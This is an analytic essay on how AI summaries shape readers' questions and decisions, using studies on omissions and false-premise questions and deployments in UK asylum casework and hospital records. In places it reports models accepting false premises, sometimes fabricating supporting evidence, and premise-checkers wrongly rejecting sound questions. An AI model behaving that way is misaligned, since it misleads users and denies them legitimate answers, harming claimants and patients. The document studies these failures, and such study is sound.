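The deliberate errors in the sign experiment were all contradictions, in which the researchers replaced a detail that participants had seen with a different one. But when Sim and colleagues examined unedited AI summaries, the most striking failures were omissions. They had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarise each of the two clips five times. As SmarterArticles reports, 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian, and on average they left out 51.6% of the central details. The instructions asked for at least 300 words about a 25-second clip, which may have encouraged padding but can hardly explain why the main event was missing.

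Someone who had watched the clip would probably notice that the collision was missing, but nothing in the summary would alert anyone else. A reader who doubts a statement in a summary can check it against the source, but to find an omission, they have to go through the source and decide whether the summary should have included each passage.

Finding omissions takes more effort than checking claims, and the difference grows with the length of the source. With accurate links to the book, a reader could check the 23 or so claims in a typical *FABLES* summary by looking up about as many passages, though some would need wider context. Finding a missing event would mean reading the book. The reading experiments with links and set questions used sources short enough to read in a few minutes, so their results probably understate how hard it is to find omissions in a long report.

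The software in *Traceable Text* lets a reader hold down a key to highlight every passage of the source that the summary covers, which leaves the omitted passages unmarked. This works well for a note that fits on one screen, but less well for a 500-page report, where most passages would be unmarked and the summary would have been right to omit nearly all of them.

Readers can sometimes tell that a text is missing information without knowing what is missing. In one experiment in *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read either a news article or a version that had been passed from one AI model to another 100 times and then put through a step meant to recover the content. Readers of the original answered 81% of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the final version. That version kept the headline facts but lost supporting details and the sources of statements.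 Its readers also rated it as less informative, at 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 7. The two groups did not differ significantly in their support for the project in the article, so people may form much the same opinion from a text that they recognise as incomplete. A single summary would normally lose less than 100 rewritings, but its readers might also have less reason to suspect a loss.

A specific question can reveal an omission, as it did for Pu's students, but only if the reader distinguishes "the summary doesn't mention it" from "it isn't in the source". How much a summary's silence means depends on its coverage. Let p be the reader's initial estimate of the chance that the source contains a certain fact, and s the chance that the summary would include it if so. After finding nothing in the summary, the reader should revise the estimate to:

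p × (1 − s) / [p × (1 − s) + 1 − p]

Suppose a parent thinks there is a 50% chance that the footbridge notice provides for a crossing guard, then reads a summary that doesn't mention one. If the summary includes 90% of such facts, the chance falls to about 9%. If it includes only half, close to the share of central details in the video summaries, the chance is still 33%. A parent who wrongly assumes 90% coverage would be much too confident that there is no guard.

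## What readers ask after seeing a summary

The parent who wondered about a crossing guard had a question before opening the summary. Many readers decide what to ask only after reading it, so the summary influences both which questions they ask and how they answer them.

### One report and three effects

Suppose a city council receives a 300-page report on a year's trial of 12 electric buses. Four of its findings matter for the council's next decision:

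- The buses cost 40% less to run than diesel ones, not counting the price of the chargers.
- In January a charger caught fire, and one depot closed for three weeks.
- The drivers' union helped to plan the trial and took no position on buying more buses.
- The council should buy 60 more buses, but only after it upgrades the power supply at its depots.

A councillor reads only this summary:

> The trial of 12 electric buses was a success. They cost 40% less to run than diesel buses, and passengers liked them. Despite opposition from the drivers' union, the report recommends buying 60 more.

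The summary could affect her questions in three ways. She doesn't ask about the fire, because nothing in the summary brings it to mind. She asks why the union opposed the buses, which is a false-premise question. And because the summary seems complete, she votes without asking whether the 40% includes the chargers or whether the recommendation has conditions.

A list of the report's topics would give her a reason to ask about the fire. It might not help her find out about the conditions, because she already had a reason to ask about the recommendation but felt no need to.

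### Gaps that readers can and can't see

Linguistic theory predicts that readers will ask fewer questions about content that a summary omits. Linguists call a question a "potential question" if a sentence raises it and the text before that sentence did not. *Which questions should I answer?* (Wu, Mangla and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea by tying every question to the sentence that prompted it. If a summary omits a sentence about a charger fire, it won't raise the questions about cause and damage that the sentence would have raised. Readers can still ask "Were there any accidents?" from general knowledge.

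Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Summarization for Longform Spoken Dialog*, watched ten people use layered summaries of seven recorded interviews, which averaged about 33 minutes. Software transcribed each interview, and a version of PEGASUS condensed the transcript into a long summary, the long summary into a medium one, and the medium one into a short one. Participants began with the short summaries, each covering one passage, and could click through to the longer ones, the transcript or the audio.

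In one interview, the investor Bill Ackman describes a tennis match. The short summary referred to the opponent, the tennis legend John McEnroe, only as "he", and many participants passed over it. In another interview, a participant read that there were "three big forces at work" and opened the transcript to find out what they were. Both summaries omitted something interesting, but only the second made the omission obvious. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people missed interesting content, though they did not measure how much.

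Participants in one study rated 556 short summaries. About one in four had a semantic error, meaning that the summary was hard to understand or did not match the recording. The meaning of 140 summaries was unclear, and participants worked it out for 92.9% of these. The table shows where they found the meaning.

| Where participants found the meaning | Share of recoveries |
|---|---|
| Medium summary | 11.5% |
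| Long summary | 19.2% |
| Transcript | 40.8% |
| Audio | 20.8% |
| Neighbouring passages | 6.9% |

Fewer than a third of the recoveries came from a longer summary. Participants said the medium and long summaries were often too similar to the short one or had the same errors. Errors can pass from one layer to the next, as in hierarchical merging. Extra layers of summary are therefore a poor substitute for access to the source.

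The recovery rate covers only problems that participants noticed, in a task that required them to judge every summary. Li and colleagues point out that subtler errors, which their study did not test for, could mislead people without their realising it. The councillor's summary is clear, so she would not notice a problem to recover from.

Wu, Mangla and colleagues did vary what a summary left out, but for a different purpose. GPT-4 wrote 50-word summaries of 34 news articles, and language models wrote five questions about each sentence. Linguistics students rated the questions from 1 to 5 for how much an answer would help someone understand the text. GPT-4 then expanded each summary to about 240 words, once normally and once with instructions to avoid the main topics. The ratings of the questions that each expanded summary answered added up to an average of 21.9 for the normal version and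 8.8 for the other.

Leaving out the main topics left many worthwhile questions unanswered. But those questions came from the 50-word summary, which mentioned the main topics, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone who had read only the altered version would have thought to ask them.

None of the studies described here directly tested whether readers ask about omitted content, which would involve giving people summaries of the same report with different omissions and recording their questions. The claim that readers don't ask is therefore a plausible inference from linguistic theory and incidents such as the one with McEnroe.

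### Questions about things the source doesn't contain

*NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) shows what people ask when they have seen only a summary. Paid online workers read the headline and summary points of a CNN article, and each wrote up to three questions. Other workers then looked for the answers in the full article. The resulting collection has 119,633 questions about 12,744 articles.

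The workers agreed that the article had no answer to 9.5% of the questions, and they could not agree on an answer to another 4.5%. So even a short summary published with the article led people to ask about things the article did not cover.

A question can be unanswerable without having a false premise. Someone might sensibly ask how much the electric buses cost to insure even if the report doesn't mention insurance. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that about 21% of naturally occurring unanswerable questions contain an assumption that can't be verified. If that share applied to *NewsQA*, about 2% of its questions would have such an assumption. Readers of a summary with hallucinations would presumably ask more of these questions.

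The *NewsQA* questions are also a filtered sample of what people wanted to know. Trischler and colleagues wanted difficult questions, so they rejected ones that shared many words with the summary points. This probably removed some questions that took a detail directly from the summary, as the councillor's question about the union does.

Some invented details seem especially likely to attract questions. When Li and colleagues tried several models before building their system, one added a named journalist whom nobody in the recording had mentioned. Another reversed a speaker's statement that Black and Latino talent is available for certain jobs. In the rating scheme of Wu, Mangla and colleagues, questions about a newly introduced person can receive the top score, so a curious reader would probably ask about the invented journalist. Someone who read the reversed statement might ask why so little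 of that talent was available.

The evidence that people ask false-premise questions after reading a faulty summary is still indirect. Question-writing programs often copy a summary's errors into their questions. People also tend to accept wrong details, as in the experiment with the stop and yield signs, so they will probably base some of their questions on those details. But these studies don't show how often this happens.

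### How current models respond to a false premise

A false-premise question does little harm if the person or machine answering it corrects the mistake. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether models do this, using about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. Each claim was put to the models in five ways, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations. Models that reasoned before answering failed to challenge false claims 26% to 42% of the time.

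The wording made a large difference. With the most forceful requests, the same models failed to challenge 37% to 70% of false claims. The councillor would therefore be safer asking "Did the union oppose the buses?" than asking for a briefing, with sources, on why it did. Sathyanathan and colleagues also examined 240 responses in which two of the models supported a false claim. In 57% of these cases, the models' reasoning expressed uncertainty. About 12% of the responses contained fabricated evidence, nearly always after a request for an article or report.

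Two other tests use different questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page about an Anthropic system card, reports how often three Claude models rejected false premises. BullshitBench uses questions that combine real technical terms in ways that make no sense. According to Arena, a site that compares AI models, three other models grade each response as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance. BullshitBench's developer, petergpt, published a result for GPT-5.5 in *BullshitBench v2* in May 2026.

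| Test | Model | False premises challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Sathyanathan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% |
| Sathyanathan and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini | 68% |
| Sathyanathan and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B | 58% |
| *Honesty & Hallucinations* | Claude Mythos Preview | 80% |
| *Honesty & Hallucinations* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% |
| *Honesty & Hallucinations* | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% |
| petergpt | GPT-5.5 chat | 34% clearly, 39% partly |

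The three tests differ in difficulty, so their percentages aren't comparable. Models have improved on BullshitBench. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time until late 2025, when Claude models began to push back more than 70% of the time. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than those in the table and may do better. Questions with false premises are harder for models than ordinary questions. In *IRB* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, GPT-5 scored 12 to 38 points lower on false-premise questions than on valid ones, depending on the category.

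Most of these tests concern facts about the world, which a model may have learned in training. It can't have learned from training whether one city's unpublished report says that a bus drivers' union opposed a purchase. If a question assumes the union did, the model needs the report and has to detect that it doesn't support the assumption.

Madiraju tested whether small models point out that a short passage lacks a fact. When asked how many settlements the Normans controlled, one model replied that the passage didn't give the number. But when the question began "given that the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants", the model multiplied the two numbers and answered 4,800. On questions about such passages, the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, pointed out a missing fact 95% of the time when asked for it, but only 53% of the time when the question included it as a premise. Two Qwen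 models pointed it out at least 94% of the time in both cases. On arithmetic problems, however, all three models did worse when the question included the missing fact as a premise.

Models were also more likely to accept an unsupported statement if they could use it to answer the question. One model was given a problem with no prices. When the question added only that Jones was born in Ohio, the model responded that there was no financial information. When the question added that Jones sold each item for $3, the model calculated the total without comment. Madiraju notes that this can be reasonable, because the instructions did not tell the models to reject information in the question, and a user may want to explore a hypothetical case. A model may not be able to distinguish the councillor's question about the union from a hypothetical one.

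### The cost of checking every question

A developer could make the model check each question's assumptions before answering. *Grounding the Ungroundable* (2026) tested this with questions about images, including some questions about objects that weren't there. A small model rejected 68 of 150 false premises while answering, but caught 138 when asked only to check what each question assumed. It evidently could spot most of the false premises but often didn't while answering.

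The check also rejected 4% of the sound questions in the researchers' practice set and 13% of those in the benchmark they were preparing for. If 50 out of 1,000 questions had false premises and the check caught 92% of them, as it did in the practice set, it would correctly reject 46 questions. It would also wrongly reject 38 sound questions at the 4% rate, or about 124 at the 13% rate, where nearly three out of four rejections would be mistakes.

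*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) finds the same problem in methods that check questions for false assumptions. These methods make models worse at answering ordinary questions because the fact-checking step tends to reject anything it can't prove. This decline doesn't show up in tests made up largely of false-premise questions. A simple instruction can also reduce accuracy. When Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question as one to answer, query or reject, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%.

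### A follow-up chat that still contains the summary

The councillor may well ask the chatbot that wrote the summary. If the conversation still contains the whole report, the model can find the passage on the union, correct the premise of her question and point out the error in its summary. But the conversation also contains the summary, whose false statement about the union is short and closely matches her question. A model that relied on the summary would repeat the error.

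The model can't correct her if the chat contains only the summary, either because she pasted it into a new chat or because the software replaced the report with it to save space. Checking her premise against the summary would confirm it. The best possible answer is that the summary doesn't give the union's reasons. A less careful model might suggest that drivers feared for their jobs. That guess would also stay in the conversation, and she might next ask how many jobs were at risk.

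The omitted fire causes a similar problem. If she asks whether there were any accidents, a model that has only the summary may answer "no", which is false.

An arithmetic experiment gives some idea of how a model handles an error in its own earlier text. Madiraju took step-by-step solutions and either deleted an intermediate number or replaced it with a wrong one. The table shows how often Gemma-4-E2B still reached the correct answer.

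| Position of the changed number | Number deleted | Number replaced with a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 42% | 19% |
| Middle | 78% | 23% |
| Late | 98% | 35% |

The model handled a gap much better than an error, and it flagged the wrong number only 34% of the time. The original problem contained all the information needed to correct the number, just as the report would contain the passage on the union. If chatbots treat their own summaries the same way, a hallucination would do more damage than an omission. The comparison is loose because the experiment tested one small model and didn't involve summaries or conversations.

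A reader can avoid much of the risk by opening a new chat with the report but not the summary. A neutral question such as "What position did the union take?" doesn't require the model to detect a false premise.

### When a summary seems to be enough

Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, tested how a summary affects what people do next. Thirty social scientists and social science students searched for publications and data for ten minutes on a familiar topic and ten minutes on an assigned one. In one search, an AI summary of the top five results appeared above the list. GPT-4o mini wrote the summary, which had up to five sentences, using the results' titles, abstracts and keywords.

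With the summary, people opened an average of 3.8 results instead of 4.7 and revised their search terms 4.3 times instead of 4.7. Neither difference was statistically significant. The averages also combine opposite trends for the two kinds of topic:

| Topic | Results opened, no summary | Results opened, with summary | Searches revised, no summary | Searches revised, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
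| Familiar | 5.8 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Assigned | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Each figure in the table comes from only about 15 people, so the differences may be due to chance. The small overall drop in opened results came entirely from familiar topics. People who already knew a topic may have needed fewer documents to confirm what was there, which would mean they used the summary efficiently rather than being misled by it.

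Schott and colleagues also review earlier research on general web search. In several studies, people who used AI chatbots or answer engines visited far fewer original sources than people who used ordinary search engines. But in an eye-tracking study of Google's AI Overviews, people looked at the overviews and considered them useful but clicked on about as many results as before. The effects may differ because a chatbot can answer follow-up questions itself, while an overview appears on a page of links.

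Readers can ask a chatbot several questions without opening any sources, so opening fewer sources doesn't necessarily mean asking fewer questions. Someone who stops after reading a summary may also have found what they wanted. In the study of recorded interviews, participants used the layered summaries freely for one recording and stopped after an average of 27% of its running time. The figure ranged from 7% for someone who wanted a general idea to 76% for someone who wanted details. Participants seem to have adjusted their effort to their goals. Six of the ten participants said they would not use the system for detailed or technical topics, especially for work or study.

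To show that people stop too soon, researchers would have to compare a summary that omits something important with one that includes it, and find that people were equally ready to stop after either. These studies didn't make that comparison, so the claim that summaries make people stop asking questions they need to ask remains unproven. The evidence that summaries reduce visits to sources is fairly direct for chatbots and weak for overviews.

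### A starting point for newcomers

All three effects occur only if the reader would otherwise have asked better questions, and a newcomer might not have asked any. In the study by Schott and colleagues, people revised their searches significantly more often on familiar topics than on assigned ones, probably because they knew more terms to try. Half of the 30 participants preferred the version with summaries, eight preferred the one without, and seven had no preference. Eight of those who preferred the summaries valued them as an overview or starting point, and one said the summary helped show whether the search terms were right.

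The *NewsQA* workers also wrote good questions from very little information. About 86% of their questions had an answer in the article, which the workers had never seen. In samples of 1,000 questions, 34% of theirs required the reader to draw an inference or combine several sentences, compared with 21% in SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. This difference may be partly because news articles are longer than single paragraphs.

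Short summaries may even be good at prompting questions because they leave so much unexplained. In Wu, Mangla and colleagues' data, 80% of questions about 50-word summaries were rated 4 or 5, compared with 50% of questions about full articles from the same collection. Language models wrote these questions, so people's own questions might be less useful. But the ratings suggest that a reader's sense of what is worth asking is a reasonable guide to what the rest of the text answers. In a sample of 311 questions, ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with how fully the rest of the text answered the question.

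A summary guides readers only to the topics it mentions, and newcomers are the least able to think of the others. Several participants in the study of recorded interviews relied on their own knowledge, which a newcomer would lack. One who worked in medicine wanted to know which types of nurses were in demand and found the answer in the long summary. Another knew how the podcast was usually structured and went straight to the middle of the recording for the part about a company's early difficulties.

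Software can help by suggesting questions based on the source instead of the summary. *Interactive Query-Assisted Summarization via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shapira, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that starts with a short extractive summary of a set of news articles. The user then types a request or clicks on a suggested one, and the system adds relevant sentences from the articles. After each step, it updates the suggestions to focus on important topics that neither the summary nor the added sentences have covered.

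Shapira and colleagues recorded 111 sessions in which six people used either this system, which updates its suggestions, or an older one whose suggestions never changed. Towards the end of a session, people's use of the suggestions rose by about 13% with the updated list and fell by about 24% with the fixed one. The two systems also wrote their summaries differently, which may have contributed to this difference. The researchers chose not to train their system on requests recorded with the older one, because what people ask depends on what a system has already shown them. They did not report whether the suggestions changed the questions people typed themselves.

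Suggested questions can also help people who are reading the source. In *How to Engage Your Readers?*, Cui, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) gave 45 people a textbook chapter with questions written by experts, questions written by a language model, or no questions beside it. The participants then summarised the chapter from memory. GPT-4 rated the informativeness of their summaries at 3.0 out of 5 with either set of questions and 2.3 without. People with questions also read more slowly, at about 1.0 word per second instead of 1.4, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. The experiment did not test questions placed beside a summary, where readers would need the source to answer any that the summary didn't cover.

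A list of suggested questions drawn from all 300 pages of the bus report might include "What happened at the depot in January?" A list drawn from the summary would have to leave that question out, and might include one about the union's opposition. The councillor could also write down a few questions before she opens the summary. She doesn't need to know anything about electric buses to ask whether there were any accidents or whether the recommendation has conditions.

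## Summarisers in hospitals and government offices

The councillor is invented, but some professionals already do much the same thing and read an AI summary of a long record before making a decision about someone. Figures exist for a UK government tool that summarises asylum interviews and for a tool in hospital record software. Users of both tools can still open the original record. It is much less clear how often they do, or whether the summaries have changed any decisions.

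### Asylum interviews in the UK

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, bases asylum decisions partly on interviews whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) justifies automating part of the reading on the grounds that transcripts take caseworkers a lot of time and mental effort, and that a summary can help them get back into a case. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcripts. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. Its *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) identifies the tool's underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

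Many caseworkers have already heard the testimony. Tuckett (2026) reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* that the government's borders inspector surveyed 252 caseworkers in July 2025. About 73% always or often used an approach called "interview-decide", in which the official who interviews a claimant also decides the claim. For these caseworkers, the summary is a reminder. In the stop-sign experiment, a wrong reminder led many people to answer incorrectly about something they had seen.

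The Home Office ran the pilot in two eight-week phases in 2024, in two offices that happened to be available. It gave the tool to 60 caseworkers in the first phase and 45 in the second, with a comparison group of 15 in each phase. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. By their own records, those with the tool reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. That implies a review took about 72 minutes without the summary and 49 with it.

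Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that caseworkers save this time only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript, because the time saved is reading time. That may be right, but someone who knows the outline of a story can also read it faster without skipping anything, and caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. A log of which pages caseworkers opened, and for how long, would help settle the question.

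Reviewers in the pilot also assessed a sample of decisions from each group. They found a similar share acceptable in both and attributed none of the faults to the tool. However, technical specialists had checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The test therefore shows how caseworkers did with summaries that had passed a human check, which are much safer to use than unchecked ones.

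The test was also too small to detect a moderate effect. Even if the reviewers had assessed all 429 logged cases, chance alone could have produced a difference of about 11 percentage points between the groups. The Home Office wrote in its key findings that the tool "did not appear" to affect decision quality, but stated flatly in its conclusion that it did not.

Of the 26 caseworkers who answered the survey after the first phase, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% said it contained the right amount of information. Six (23%) were not fully confident in it. To keep the pilot technically simple, the designers had left out references showing where in the transcript each statement came from. Some caseworkers said they saved little time for this reason. In *Traceable Text*, links between a summary and its source greatly affected whether people resolved conflicts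 between the two.

### The rollout and the 203 checked summaries

The tool went live on 27 April 2026, according to a written answer to Parliament by the minister then responsible (Norris, 2026, in *Asylum*). Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that the department's regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document. In October a Home Office spokesperson said that staff cannot use the tools in isolation and that the department had committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

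The first safeguard depends on caseworkers having time to read. In the inspector's survey, carried out before the rollout, 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level, and 84% thought senior managers put quantity first. Such pressure gives caseworkers a reason to rely on a summary, regardless of the rule. The survey doesn't show whether they do, since only six of the 252 respondents had used the summarisation tool.

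Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. Illingworth reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 without a stated result. Summaries that failed or raised a concern could go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. The table compares these results with those from the pilot's screening.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | all | 203 |
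| Grounds for rejection | inaccurate, or missing information | not useful for orientation, or a low score for consistency |
| Share rejected | 9% | 22% at the first review, 15% at the second |

The Open Rights Group concludes that error rates have risen since the pilot. Both later figures are higher, but the grounds for rejection had changed, so part of the difference may come from the change in marking. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the margin of error alone puts the first-review failure rate between about 17% and 28%. Nearly half of the summaries that reached the second review passed it, which suggests that specialists don't always agree on what counts as a failure.

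According to a freedom of information reply quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if the specialist considers it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores its consistency at 2 or below. Relevance, one of three other criteria on the marking form, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail. A summary that accurately described a claimant's journey but omitted the arrest on which the claim rests would pass unless the specialist considered it not useful for orientation. The 22% therefore mainly measures faithfulness and general usefulness, and the rate of serious omissions could be higher or lower.

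The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the group's estimate that the 203 summaries were about 0.3% of roughly 70,000 cases processed in the period. The estimate assumes four full months of use, but the tool went live near the end of April, so the true share is probably closer to 0.4%, and the number of summaries is unknown.

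A sample of 203 summaries is large enough to give a rough failure rate, however many summaries there are, but checking that sample does very little to protect individual claimants. If the tool had written 50,000 summaries and 22% of them were bad, about 11,000 bad summaries would have gone to caseworkers, and the specialists would have caught 45 of them.

Caseworkers can report the rest to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth reasonably takes this number to reflect how the inbox is used, not how accurate the summaries are. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, found a similar pattern with a hospital's AI assistant. Users sent less feedback after the hospital-wide launch than during the pilot, and Yuksel recommended automated monitoring in addition to user feedback.

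### What caseworkers and claimants can check

A caseworker who doubts a summary can go back to the transcript, and can sometimes question the source in person. Between October 2024 and June 2025, about 18% of completed interviews led to a further one, according to Tuckett. Most readers of summaries can't question the source, though some offices had banned interviews that continue in a second session. Before checking the transcript or asking more questions, the caseworker must suspect that something is wrong or missing. The Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* states that caseworkers don't have to verify the AI text against the original. They must still read all the evidence, but they can read both texts without comparing them.

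Claimants know what happened in their interviews and could easily spot an omission. They may correct the interview record, but they cannot see or correct the summary. Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office does not specifically tell claimants that it has used AI.

In March 2026 the Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned. The opinion concluded that the department's use of the tools is probably unlawful, partly because applicants may have no chance to correct inaccurate personal data. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, it also stressed that the tools write new text for the caseworker and do not simply organise existing material. The opinion is a lawyer's argument for a client, and a court might disagree.

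Nobody appears to have published a test of decisions since the rollout. The Open Rights Group points out that the monthly number of initial decisions fell by about 42% from the same period in 2025, while the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. These figures cast doubt on claims of greater efficiency, but they don't isolate the tool's effect. The backlog had already fallen from 97,787 cases at the end of 2023 to below 50,000 in November 2025, leaving fewer cases to decide.

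The Home Office could make a better comparison by applying its existing quality marking to decisions made since April 2026 and recording which ones involved a summary that later failed a check. For the year to October 2025, the inspectors calculated from the department's quality scores that 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory, while the department's own analysis gave 62%.

### A summary tool in hospital records

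Epic, which makes medical records software, offers a tool called IP Insights that summarises a patient's notes. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated it across a health system with seven hospitals and published the results as a preprint in August 2026. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the team examined 706 summaries from 445 hospital stays or visits.

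The 12% is a share of statements, not of summaries. The researchers built an automatic detector that split each summary into "atomic content units", which are much like atomic claims, and looked for hallucinations among them. They developed it on 30 summaries, tested it on five others, and then ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 units in those 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 units in an average summary. That is more errors per summary than the five or so that clinicians found in Adams and colleagues' audit of hospital-stay summaries, but a smaller share of the statements.

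Physicians agreed with the detector on 96.95% of the 295 units in the five test summaries and disagreed on nine. If the same rate of disagreement held for the other 671 summaries, the true share of hallucinations would be between about 9% and 15%. The lower figure assumes that all the disagreements were false alarms, and the higher figure assumes they were all missed hallucinations. But five summaries are a weak basis for this estimate, because a detector that works on simple cases may do badly on complicated ones.

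Yesil Science describes the flagged units as fabricated, which is too strong if the detector also flagged real events with a wrong date or dose, as it should under most definitions of hallucination. The reported figures also don't separate harmless errors from dangerous ones, so 11.79% could mean very different levels of risk.

The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. This percentage counts notes rather than facts, so it does not measure coverage or support Yesil Science's interpretation that the tool ignored more than 94% of the patient's history. Hospital notes repeat one another heavily, and a good discharge summary may contain most of what matters from dozens of earlier entries. But if an allergy appears only in a note that the tool did not select, the model cannot include it.

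Summaries of the same case also varied. Among 385 pairs in which the tool generated a summary again, 37.9% had the same meaning, including the 32.7% with identical wording. The other 62% differed in content, though they did not necessarily contradict each other. For example, one version may have mentioned a test that the other left out. Two doctors who open a summary of the same patient could therefore start with different facts and have no reason to suspect it.

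Nearly all the clinicians surveyed (97.8%) found the tool easy to use, but only 46.1% used it frequently and 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient. Of those surveyed, 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. Yesil Science presents this figure as a sign of distrust, but it could equally be a sign of too much trust, since the average summary contained about seven flagged statements.

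Clinicians can still open the full record, and the best question to ask of it is often one the summary doesn't suggest, such as whether any note mentions a reaction to a drug. Some hospitals give them a tool for asking such questions. Yuksel studied one at a European university hospital that retrieves passages from the patient's record and answers questions about them. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it. Such a system can also miss the right passage, but its users aren't limited to one generic summary.

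Yesil Science reports results for IP Insights on the summaries and the clinicians' opinions of them. It reports no measure of whether a summary changed a diagnosis or treatment, or of how often clinicians caught an error by checking the notes.

### Disclosure, older models and the missing comparison with staff

Most of what the public knows about the asylum tool comes from a department that promotes it and a group that wants to stop it. The Home Office published its pilot evaluation but has refused to release the instructions given to the model. The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision by the UK's information regulator, upheld the department's refusal to release further material on the pilot tests. The regulator accepted that the law protects government policy development and information received in confidence. Outsiders therefore can't check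 the published summary of the pilot against the full results, though the refusal doesn't imply that the withheld results were bad.

The Open Rights Group had to assemble its account from parliamentary answers, ministers' letters and freedom of information replies, and it naturally highlights the failures. Its complaint that there is no independent audit may soon be addressed. According to *WIRED*, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, the borders inspectorate has asked the group for more information while choosing next year's inspections, but has not confirmed that it will investigate.

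Tools in live use can also run on much older models than those in current research. GPT-4o, which the Home Office reportedly uses, dates from 2024. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic tool at UC San Diego Health that ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4. That model could handle 8,192 tokens, including its own output, or about 5,000 to 6,500 words by Google's estimate. The tool therefore used only discharge summaries and certain physicians' notes. A limit like this could explain why a tool leaves most of a record unused, though IP Insights may have a different limit.

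These error rates may not apply to the next version of either tool, because a newer model with a context window of a million tokens could read far more of the record. Errors still affect the people whose cases the current versions summarise. An organisation that changes the model needs to repeat its checks, because a pilot of one version is weak evidence about another.

Users' ratings can't fill the gap, because users can rate only the errors they notice. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* reports a trial of another summary tool in outpatient clinics, in which 86% of clinicians rated the tool accurate and 95% rated it safe. More than half thought it saved time, but the measured saving averaged 18 seconds per visit and was not statistically significant. Clinicians who had spent the longest on each record saved 49 seconds, but some of them would probably have sped up anyway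 if their first measurements came from an unusually slow period.

Neither the 22% nor the 12% has a matching figure for summaries written by staff. Studies that compared the two have had mixed results. NYU Langone Health tested an Epic tool on 100 hospital admissions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the physician-written ones, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the summaries that had started as AI drafts. The junior doctors may have trusted the polished text too much. On simulated primary care records, *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* found about as many inaccuracies in the clinicians' summaries as in the AI's.

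For asylum claims, the alternative to using an AI summary is usually a caseworker working from the transcript without one. Caseworkers make mistakes this way too. Before the rollout, the inspector's team examined 102 case files and found poor recording and assessment of relevant facts. A fair trial would give similar cases to caseworkers with and without unscreened summaries. Reviewers who don't know which caseworkers had summaries would then check each decision for facts in the transcript that it missed or got wrong.
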